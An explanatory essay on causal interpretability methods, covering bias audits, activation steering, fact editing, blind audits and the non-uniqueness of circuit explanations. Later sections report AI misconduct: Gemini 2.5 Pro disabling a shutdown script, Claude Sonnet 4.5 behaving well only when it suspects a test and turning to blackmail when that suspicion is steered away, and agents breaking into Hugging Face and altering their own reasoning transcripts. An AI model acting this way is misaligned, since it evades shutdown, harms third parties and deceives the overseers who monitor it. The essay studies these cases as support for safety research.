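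The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed in place, but interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where bias appeared, it always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and didn't reveal the bias.

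This is direct evidence that low sensitivity in a test doesn't guarantee low sensitivity in use. It is less clear that the added details created the bias. Suppose men's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and equally experienced women score 2 points lower. With a pass mark of 20, 97.7% of the men and 96.4% of the women pass. With a pass mark of 40, 50% of the men and 42% of the women pass. The penalty is the same in both cases, but the gap grows from 1.3 percentage points to about 8. A prompt that makes a model more selective could likewise expose a bias that was already there.

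An auditor can check for this by comparing the model's confidence as well as its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested the open model Gemma-3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Confidence was measured as the difference between the logits for approval and denial. Neither the approval rates nor the confidence showed racial bias.

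Asking a model only one question may also miss a bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used identical résumés with men's and women's names and asked several hiring questions, including how qualified the candidate was. It concludes that measuring a model's underlying bias requires many different probes, including questions the model may rarely encounter. This matters in practice because New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

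### Changing race and gender inside the network

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing activations. They ran open models on a separate set of artificial texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u, which is a weighted combination of activations. They then set every input's position along that direction to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

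v′ = v + (b − v·u) u

Here v is the original activation, v·u is its position along the direction, and v′ is the edited activation. If the averages for Black and white candidates are 3 and 5, every candidate ends up at 4. In the hiring tests, this edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all. In the settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

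The result is good evidence that the direction carried most of the bias, but it doesn't prove that the direction represents only race. The evidence is stronger because the researchers had found the direction in different texts. Still, if the texts about Black people also suggested poverty, for example, the edit would remove some of that signal too.

Tripathy and Buckmann made the opposite kind of change. They calculated the average difference μ between the activations for Black-associated and white-associated names, and added a multiple of it to an application's activations:

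new activation = old activation ± α × μ

At some layers, this reversed almost all the decisions. In Gemma-3, pushing applications with white-associated names towards the Black average changed many decisions, while pushing in the opposite direction changed far fewer. In Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed. The average difference grew through Gemma-3's layers, although the same change affected decisions much less in the later layers. Adding the difference from a late layer at a middle one strongly affected decisions, so the late-layer difference was not just accumulated noise.

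Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that a model can make fair decisions while containing a racial signal that could affect them. Adding μ once is roughly equivalent to changing the name, which had not produced biased decisions, but they used values of α from 5 to 40. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when the signal is at least five times its normal average size, which is weak evidence about how the model treats ordinary applicants. Karvonen and Marks instead removed a difference that was already present, and the bias shrank. This is much better evidence that the difference was affecting decisions.

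Another of Tripathy and Buckmann's results is more relevant to ordinary use. They had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, and some versions produced significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names without explicitly calling for discrimination. An employer is unlikely to arrive at such a prompt by accident, but the result again shows that an audit's findings under one prompt may not hold under another.

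### What does a name signal?

A name can suggest someone's class, age, religion or nationality as well as race and sex. If a model rejects more applicants called Lakisha than applicants called Emily, it may be reacting to any of these. Tripathy and Buckmann used 15 names for each race, which reduces the influence of any single name. They also compared names within the same race to check whether any change of name would produce a similar internal difference. Neither precaution separates race from class if most of the names typical of one race also suggest the same social class.

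Whether this is a flaw depends partly on the dispute about race as a cause. If race is a separate attribute, researchers have to distinguish its effect from that of class. If assumptions about class are part of what it means to perceive someone as Black, removing them would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore criticise most interpretations of name-swapping studies for treating race as an isolated trait. The applicant loses the job either way, but the distinction could matter to an engineer trying to fix the model.

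Taking names off applications may not remove all signs of an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés and found that models favoured candidates from some colleges over others. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. They acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. Editing the race direction significantly reduced the bias, which is their best evidence that race was involved.

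Swapping names also leaves the rest of the application unchanged, so it can't detect effects that run through education or experience. In the employer's model, changing Dina's name and recorded sex would reveal the 2-point penalty but not the 10 points she loses because she has less experience.

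## Do causal explanations help to find and fix faults?

Suppose a model that should detect cows in photographs often reports one in an empty field. An engineer finds an internal "grass" feature that pushes the model towards "cow", and disables it. If the feature caused the mistakes, they should stop, and nothing else should get worse. Each step of this argument needs its own evidence:

1. Finding the cause: changing the feature changes the answer on photographs the model got wrong.
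2. Making the repair: the permanent change has the same effect as the temporary one in the experiment.
3. Removing the fault: the mistakes also stop on new photographs of empty fields.
4. Avoiding harm: the model's other answers stay as good as before.

In the best-known test, the location of a cause was not the best place to make the repair, although engineers often assume that it is.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

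Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts in language models. Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP layer as a table that links subjects to facts, and writes a new entry into it. For example, an edit might make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such edits work because tracing finds the right layer.

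They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, trying nine layers in all. They measured success by

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or 0.90.

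Edits to a fact did not work better at layers where tracing found a large effect for that fact, although they should if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

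These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because nearly all the edits succeeded. The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the rest. There was little other variation for tracing to explain.

In further experiments, Hase and colleagues combined four editing methods with five tasks, which included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and getting the model to give the right answer to a prompt containing the same noise that causal tracing adds. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. This left more for the tracing effect to explain than before, but adding it never explained more than another 3.2%. The link was strongest for the noisy prompts, the task most like tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked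 better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

The conclusion also held for a second set of facts, for GPT-2 XL, and for a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero. But the researchers tested only short English statements of fact, on models that are tiny by 2026 standards. They don't dismiss tracing. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens.

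The result matters beyond editing because researchers often check where a behaviour is located by intervening there and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Edits at layer 6 worked about as well for facts that tracing had located in other layers as for facts it had located in layer 6. If the tracing was right, an edit at layer 6 is about equally likely to succeed whether or not the fact is located there, so its success is almost no evidence of the fact's location.

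### Overriding a fact without removing it

A transformer builds up information gradually over many layers, so Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to a layer that doesn't hold the fact can work by overriding what the other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose layer 6 gives "Paris" a 4-point lead over "Rome" when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and no other layer affects either score. Removing layer 6's contribution eliminates the lead, so tracing correctly identifies layer 6 as the source. But an engineer who wants the answer "Rome" can edit layer 12 to add 6 points to "Rome" whenever the prompt mentions the tower. "Rome" then wins by 2 points, although layer 6's contribution is unchanged.

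Layer 12 may even be the better place to edit. If layer 6 uses the same weights for every Paris landmark, changing them could also change the model's answer for the Louvre's location to Rome.

The right place for an edit also depends on the purpose of the repair. Overriding is enough to correct an answer. But if the engineer wanted to delete dangerous knowledge, it would matter where the knowledge is, because anyone who disabled the edit at layer 12 could get it back.

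The effect of a change also depends on what later layers do with it. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour. This fits the example, in which an edit succeeds because of its effect on the final scores, not because of what the layer held before.

### Removing a misleading cue

Causal analysis has been more useful for finding cues that a model shouldn't use. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced model behaviour to learned features instead of whole attention heads or neurons. Their repair method, SHIFT, ablates the features that a person judges irrelevant to a classifier's task. The classifier generalised better after this change.

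The cow detector shows how this can work. Suppose it computes

score = cow + 2 × grass

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and it reports a cow if the score is above 0.5. A cow on a beach scores 1, which gives the right answer, but an empty field scores 2, which gives the wrong one. With the grass feature set to zero, the cow on the beach still scores 1 and the empty field scores 0, so both answers are right. The person who rejected the grass feature didn't need any photographs of empty fields, which is a real advantage if the training data contain none.

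The repair works only if the model has also learned the proper cue. The classifier described earlier, which responds only to grass, would never detect a cow again after its grass feature was disabled. People can also misjudge what a feature does. If the one they label "grass" also helps the model recognise a cow's outline, disabling it will make the model worse at recognising cows, so they still need to test the repaired model on other photographs.

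Another option is to disable the cue during training, so that the model has to learn something else. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang fine-tuned models on data where every example contained a misleading cue. They wanted to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several attempts failed, including removing the unwanted concept from the gradients, but ablating the parts of the activations that represented the concept worked. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

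### Searching for a planted fault

In a blind audit, one group gives a model a fault and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group knows the fault, so it can check an explanation against it instead of relying on whether the explanation sounds plausible. A Google DeepMind post describes an audit in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and others practised extracting it. The post counts this among the successes of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as learned features.

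Success in an audit is evidence that internal methods help only if investigators without them do worse. Investigators might also learn the model's goal by talking to it or, if they have the training data, by searching for odd documents. A fair comparison therefore has to vary access to the network's internals separately from access to the data.

A result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) partly meets this requirement. The researchers tested AI agents that carry out a whole investigation of an intentionally misaligned model. Agents with the researchers' new tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, so at least in those cases they can't have found the fault by searching the data.

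The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate estimates, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

The description doesn't have to be true, however. If the first model wrote "harbour" whenever an activation represented suspicion of being tested, the second could learn what "harbour" stood for and rebuild the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor.

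For this reason, the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. Even an accurate description of what an activation contains does not show whether that content caused the fault.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning a model for one specific goal could leave a clearer trace than a tendency that emerged gradually. A high success rate in audits of planted faults may therefore not carry over to natural ones.

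### A repaired test with two explanations

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model, used internal methods on an unplanted fault in the safety test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but wrote in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test.

Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. One came from the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from these directions by subtracting them from its activations as it ran. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

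This is good evidence that the researchers could control the behaviour and that the original score of zero was misleading. Google DeepMind reports a hidden rate of roughly 8%, but that is close to the maximum, and most settings gave between 0 and 5%. The rate of harmful actions without suspicion could be anywhere in this range, or outside it if the steering had side effects.

The experiment doesn't settle why suspicion mattered. According to Google DeepMind, the model recognised the test and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass it. Henry says Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. If either is right, removing the suspicion should bring back some harmful actions, so the result is little evidence for one explanation over the other. Google DeepMind also reports that several directions fully suppressed talk of tests without producing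 blackmail, one of the harmful actions. Either those directions left some unspoken suspicion in place, or the ones that did produce blackmail changed more than suspicion.

Being able to control the model's behaviour was enough to show the auditors that they shouldn't trust the test. To predict how the model will behave outside tests, they would need to know whether it behaves well only to pass or sometimes needs reminding of its principles. A model that behaves well only to pass is more dangerous.

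### Judging tools by what they achieve

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the Sonnet case to argue for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It now chooses a practical goal, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, using more complicated ones only if they do better.

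The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of this change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress largely by how accurately they reproduced activations. It had predicted that classifiers built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false, and the autoencoders did similarly poorly at removing knowledge from models. In the Sonnet audit, they did no better than a direction computed from one pair of prompts. The team still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

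Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining the network's internals. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

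This is still a causal explanation, but of the model's function instead of its computation. The experiment shows that the ambiguity in the instructions made a difference. It is weaker evidence that the model was merely confused, because a model with some tendency to avoid shutdown might also obey clearer instructions. But clarifying the instructions was an easy and effective way to stop the behaviour in this setting.

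A repair can also succeed without any diagnosis. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which its model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to do better on public benchmarks. Claude found fixes for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, such as violating people's privacy, and these fixes raised the scores without degrading the models' capabilities. Repairs that rely on finding an internal cause should now be compared with this approach, including in new situations, since training against a benchmark can improve the score more than the behaviour.

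The same problem affects the pragmatic approach. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a stand-in task, the less it is likely to reflect the real goal. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that reacts only to statements such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

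Others think the team gave up on full understanding too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first re-expressing them as learned features. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Henry notes that the figures come from preliminary audits, and that the one graph of a trillion-parameter model shows a hand-picked part of it. If the hypothesis is right, it should eventually lead to better repairs, which Google DeepMind would accept as evidence whatever method produced them.

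There is less evidence about whether causal explanations help people debug. A good experiment would give engineers the same faulty models, provide causal explanations to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' repairs on new cases. Such studies appear to be scarce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' benchmark uses AI agents as investigators instead of people. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) says current methods rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes a system in which experts in other fields could question a model and order corrections.

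### How developers use these methods

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to explain networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

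The team therefore works on monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also uses internal methods before it releases a model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 in its pre-deployment audit, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The interpretability team also investigates the causes of incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude on real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation influenced its decision, both of which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability.

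Investigators elsewhere have had to work without such tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened. According to Henry, their evidence was the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and its 91-page report never mentions activations.

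OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. A simple tool would therefore probably have been enough to detect the attack. Explaining it is harder, because the investigators couldn't test their explanations on the model itself and had to rely on records that the agents had partly altered.

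## Can several mechanisms pass the same causal tests?

An explanation that passes every causal test may have rivals that pass too. In some networks there are thousands of them.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every possible explanation and count those that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does this for a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

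One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. To test this strategy, the researchers listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, ran each part alone, and kept the ones that made no mistakes. For each of these perfect circuits, they listed, layer by layer, every logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted each neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

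The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. The researchers took two of the several ways to compute XOR from simpler gates, tried every assignment of neurons to the intermediate steps, and kept the assignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. After they removed redundant versions, 159 perfect mappings remained, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

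The larger of these totals is partly due to a lenient test. A second XOR network, which the paper describes in more detail, shows why. In one interpretation of one of its circuits, neuron P is 1 when the two inputs are equal, and neuron Q is 1 when they differ. The output neuron combines P and Q, and four different gates fit its behaviour.

| P | Q | Does any input produce this? | Copy Q | Not P | P implies Q | Q and not P |
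|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gates differ only on input combinations that never occur, so the count includes all four. An experimenter could rule some of them out by setting both P and Q to 1 and reading the output, but the circuit-first strategy doesn't require that experiment.

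Interchange interventions are a stricter test, and far fewer explanations pass it. The second network had 114,230 circuit interpretations, but only four of the 56 XOR formulas that the researchers tried on it had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. Some of these are near-duplicates. For example, the formulas "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" assign the same neurons to the same distinctions and only swap the labels 0 and 1. But some real ambiguity remains, because either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could correspond to "at least one".

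The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But swapping either of two neurons can have the effect the algorithm predicts, so the two results don't conflict. The conflict arises when someone adds that one of these explanations is how the network computes XOR. The paper lists several well-known studies that refer to "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one.

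The paper compares having several explanations that pass the same tests to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that works. Someone deciding which neurons to monitor for a dangerous computation has more reason to worry, because a computation with two possible locations might need two monitors.

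### From tiny networks to large ones

The researchers repeated the counts on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers had to skip circuits that used most of the network.

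Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. A likely reason is that a network computing more gates has fewer spare neurons that could support an alternative explanation.

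A large language model has far more neurons than these toy networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also performs far more tasks, which should reduce it. The toy results can't show which effect is larger.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1. This final section was small enough to search, and it contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of them forms a perfect circuit for the whole network when combined with all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that real images and wide early layers don't remove the ambiguity. It is weaker evidence about networks that are wide throughout, because the researchers built in the narrow section.

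The paper argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. Some evidence suggests that it persists in GPT-2 small, where a smaller circuit for choosing a name matched the full model's performance more closely than the 26-head circuit did.

### A map that supplies the answers

The XOR mappings assigned whole neurons to each variable. Distributed alignment search is more flexible because it can rotate the activations first, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction forbids maps that are more flexible still. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

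- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
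- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights if the computer stores numbers exactly. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

The adding network from earlier shows how the proof works. Suppose it really does add the first two numbers and then the third. A rival algorithm adds the last two numbers and then the first. With [1, 3, 5] as the base and [4, 5, 6] as the source, swapping in the rival's intermediate sum should give 1 + 11 = 12. A map that makes this happen can be built as follows, showing just two coordinates of one layer:

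1. Give every input its own code number, such as 17 for the base and 42 for the source. The map turns the base's activations into (17, 17) and the source's into (42, 42). The first coordinate represents the rival's intermediate sum. It can do so because the code 42 identifies the input [4, 5, 6], whose last two numbers add up to 11.
2. Swap the first coordinate. The result is (42, 17), which no input ever produces.
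3. Since no input produces it, the map is free to turn (42, 17) back into any activations that aren't already taken. Choose some that make the network output 12.
4. Run the rest of the network. It outputs 12, as the rival algorithm predicts.

There are always enough free activations for step 3. If the network rounds its output to a whole number, activations that lead to 12 will still lead to 12 after a tiny change, so there are uncountably many of them, and only countably many combinations need one. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables.

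For the true algorithm, the map would instead turn (42, 17) into activations that lead to 14. Both algorithms would score 100%, although the network follows only one of them. The map works as a table of answers, and whoever builds it must already know the algorithm's predictions. With maps this flexible, a false hypothesis is as certain to pass as a true one, so a perfect score is no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

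### Perfect scores from an untrained model

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn one for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to complete sentences like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Swapping in the value from a sentence where the first person gives the drink should change the answer from Mary to John.

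The map was a reversible neural network trained on a million swaps. On sentences it had not seen in training, it reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% in untrained Pythia models, which had random weights and could not do the task.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, but the proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap, and the experiments scored only runs with swaps. Without a swap, the map translates the activations and then translates them straight back, so the output is the network's own, and the map can't correct it if it's wrong. After a swap, the map determines the activations that the rest of the network receives, so it can supply the right answer even if the network could never have produced it on its own.

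The earlier formula for interchange-intervention accuracy includes runs that use the same input as both base and source. But with 1,000 inputs, these are only 1,000 of the million pairs, and a network that got all of them wrong could still score 99.9%. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the untrained model under the full definition, but this failure barely lowers the usual score. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy alongside the score would make the failure visible. This doesn't help with models that can do the task, and the theorem applies in full to those models.

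Learned maps are less powerful than the theorem's ideal map. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on networks trained on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. The map scored close to 100% in every layer for the algorithm that checks both pairs, but no better than guessing for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity. The map had enough capacity to memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one. When trained on 1,000 swaps, it scored above 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55% even on the training data.

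In their most useful comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to follow one algorithm and others to follow a second algorithm for the same task, then tested each network for both. The task uses three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match, checks whether the last two both match, and joins the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and joins the results with "and". The table gives approximate scores for the second layer.

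| Algorithm built into the network | Rotation, built-in algorithm | Rotation, other algorithm | Flexible map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands" joined by "or" | 1.00 | 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| Two checks joined by "and" | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The rotation distinguished the built-in algorithm from its rival, and the flexible map did not. But the comparison favours rotations, because the training forced each variable into its own group of neurons, where even a search without rotation could find it. A network trained without that constraint might store its variables in a way that only a more flexible map could separate.

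### Rocks, calculators and control

Philosophers have argued about unrestricted maps for decades. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to the "triviality arguments" of Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). These arguments target the idea that an object performs a computation whenever some mapping links its states to the computation's states. On that view, a rock warming in the sun would count as adding 2 and 3 if we labeled its successive states with those of a calculator doing the sum.

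David Chalmers influentially replied that, to perform a computation, an object must have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. We can't tell from the labels on the rock what it would have done with 2 and 4. Causal abstraction already includes causal requirements like these, since it assigns variables to separate coordinates and tests what happens when someone changes them. Many philosophers assumed such requirements would block the triviality arguments, so Geiger and colleagues describe the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, whereas the rock argument covers an object that doesn't add numbers at all.

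They accept the conclusion and say that the network implements every one of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each map gives control over the network. The map shows which activations to set to get the output that would follow from a different intermediate sum, and it makes it possible to change one variable without disturbing the others. Accounts of causal explanation that focus on manipulation seem to require nothing more.

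Geiger and colleagues argue that the contrived maps lack explanatory value. People usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have already observed, including what a system will do with new inputs, how it will change with further training, and how well it will cope with a task that nobody has precisely defined. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and correctly says "yes" when both pairs match or neither does, and "no" when only one pair matches. If she does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A table that lists the right answer for every combination of shapes and faces does not predict how she would do with arrows.

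Their concession about control may be too generous. To build the map for the adding network, someone had to work out that the answer after the swap should be 12 and then find activations that produce 12. With that information, they could have set the activations directly, without referring to an intermediate sum. The map offers useful control only if it also works for swaps that its builder didn't have to solve in advance, which is the same requirement as for prediction.

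### Predicting cases outside the test

The result of the Pythia experiment depended on which new cases the researchers chose. The original test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested completely different names, the flexible map no longer worked in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained version it still scored 100%, and a rotation also did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, which the original test had not done. The experiment used only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether new names would also distinguish two rival algorithms in the trained model.

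A more practical test is whether the variables in an explanation help to predict when a model will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied this with tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling knowledge and following instructions. They proposed two methods:

- Counterfactual simulation checks whether the key variables of the algorithm are present in the model's activations for the new input.
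- Value probing uses the values of those variables to predict whether the answer is correct.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Both methods scored highly on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they outperformed methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

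Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with the price comparison that researchers had studied in Alpaca. A new prompt might give the price in Turkish lira. If the place where researchers found the lower-limit variable in earlier swaps still represents whether the price is above that limit, the model's answer is probably right. If it doesn't, the model has probably failed to connect the new prompt with its usual procedure.

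This is good evidence that causal tests can find something stable about a model. If the variables had been artefacts of the search, we would not expect them to predict errors on unfamiliar inputs better than other features do. But the result doesn't show that the alignment is unique, because two alignments that pick out equivalent information in different places could predict errors equally well. According to Geiger and colleagues, the study also used only linear maps, so it doesn't show whether a more flexible map would have predicted worse.

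### Linearity, simplicity or generalisation?

Each proposed way of ruling out contrived explanations relies on an assumption about how networks work.

Restricting researchers to rotations and other linear maps assumes that networks store variables along straight directions in the space of activations. One reason to expect this is that later layers take weighted sums of their inputs, so they can easily read information in that form. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but this is limited evidence because most studies have searched only for linear ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store variables in a way a linear search could miss. The direction of the activations indicates which symbol to repeat, and their size indicates its position.

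Requiring maps to be linear also doesn't make explanations unique. The 159 mappings in the XOR network all used whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations. Linearity guards against maps that do all the computation themselves, but a network can still fit several descriptions.

In the largest Pythia model, the rotation's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer flexible map scored close to 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linearity but say they can't justify it formally. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may supply part of the answer themselves.

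To prefer simple explanations is to assume that networks find simple solutions and that researchers can agree on what counts as simple. Geiger and colleagues make a reasonable case for the first assumption. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact rules, and that some networks replace memorised answers with a general algorithm around the time they begin to handle new cases.

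The second assumption is more of a problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the paper questions whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. With alignment maps, researchers also have to weigh simplicity against accuracy, for example when deciding whether a rotation that scores 90% is better evidence than an eight-layer map that scores 100%. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A similar dispute over probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, was never settled either.

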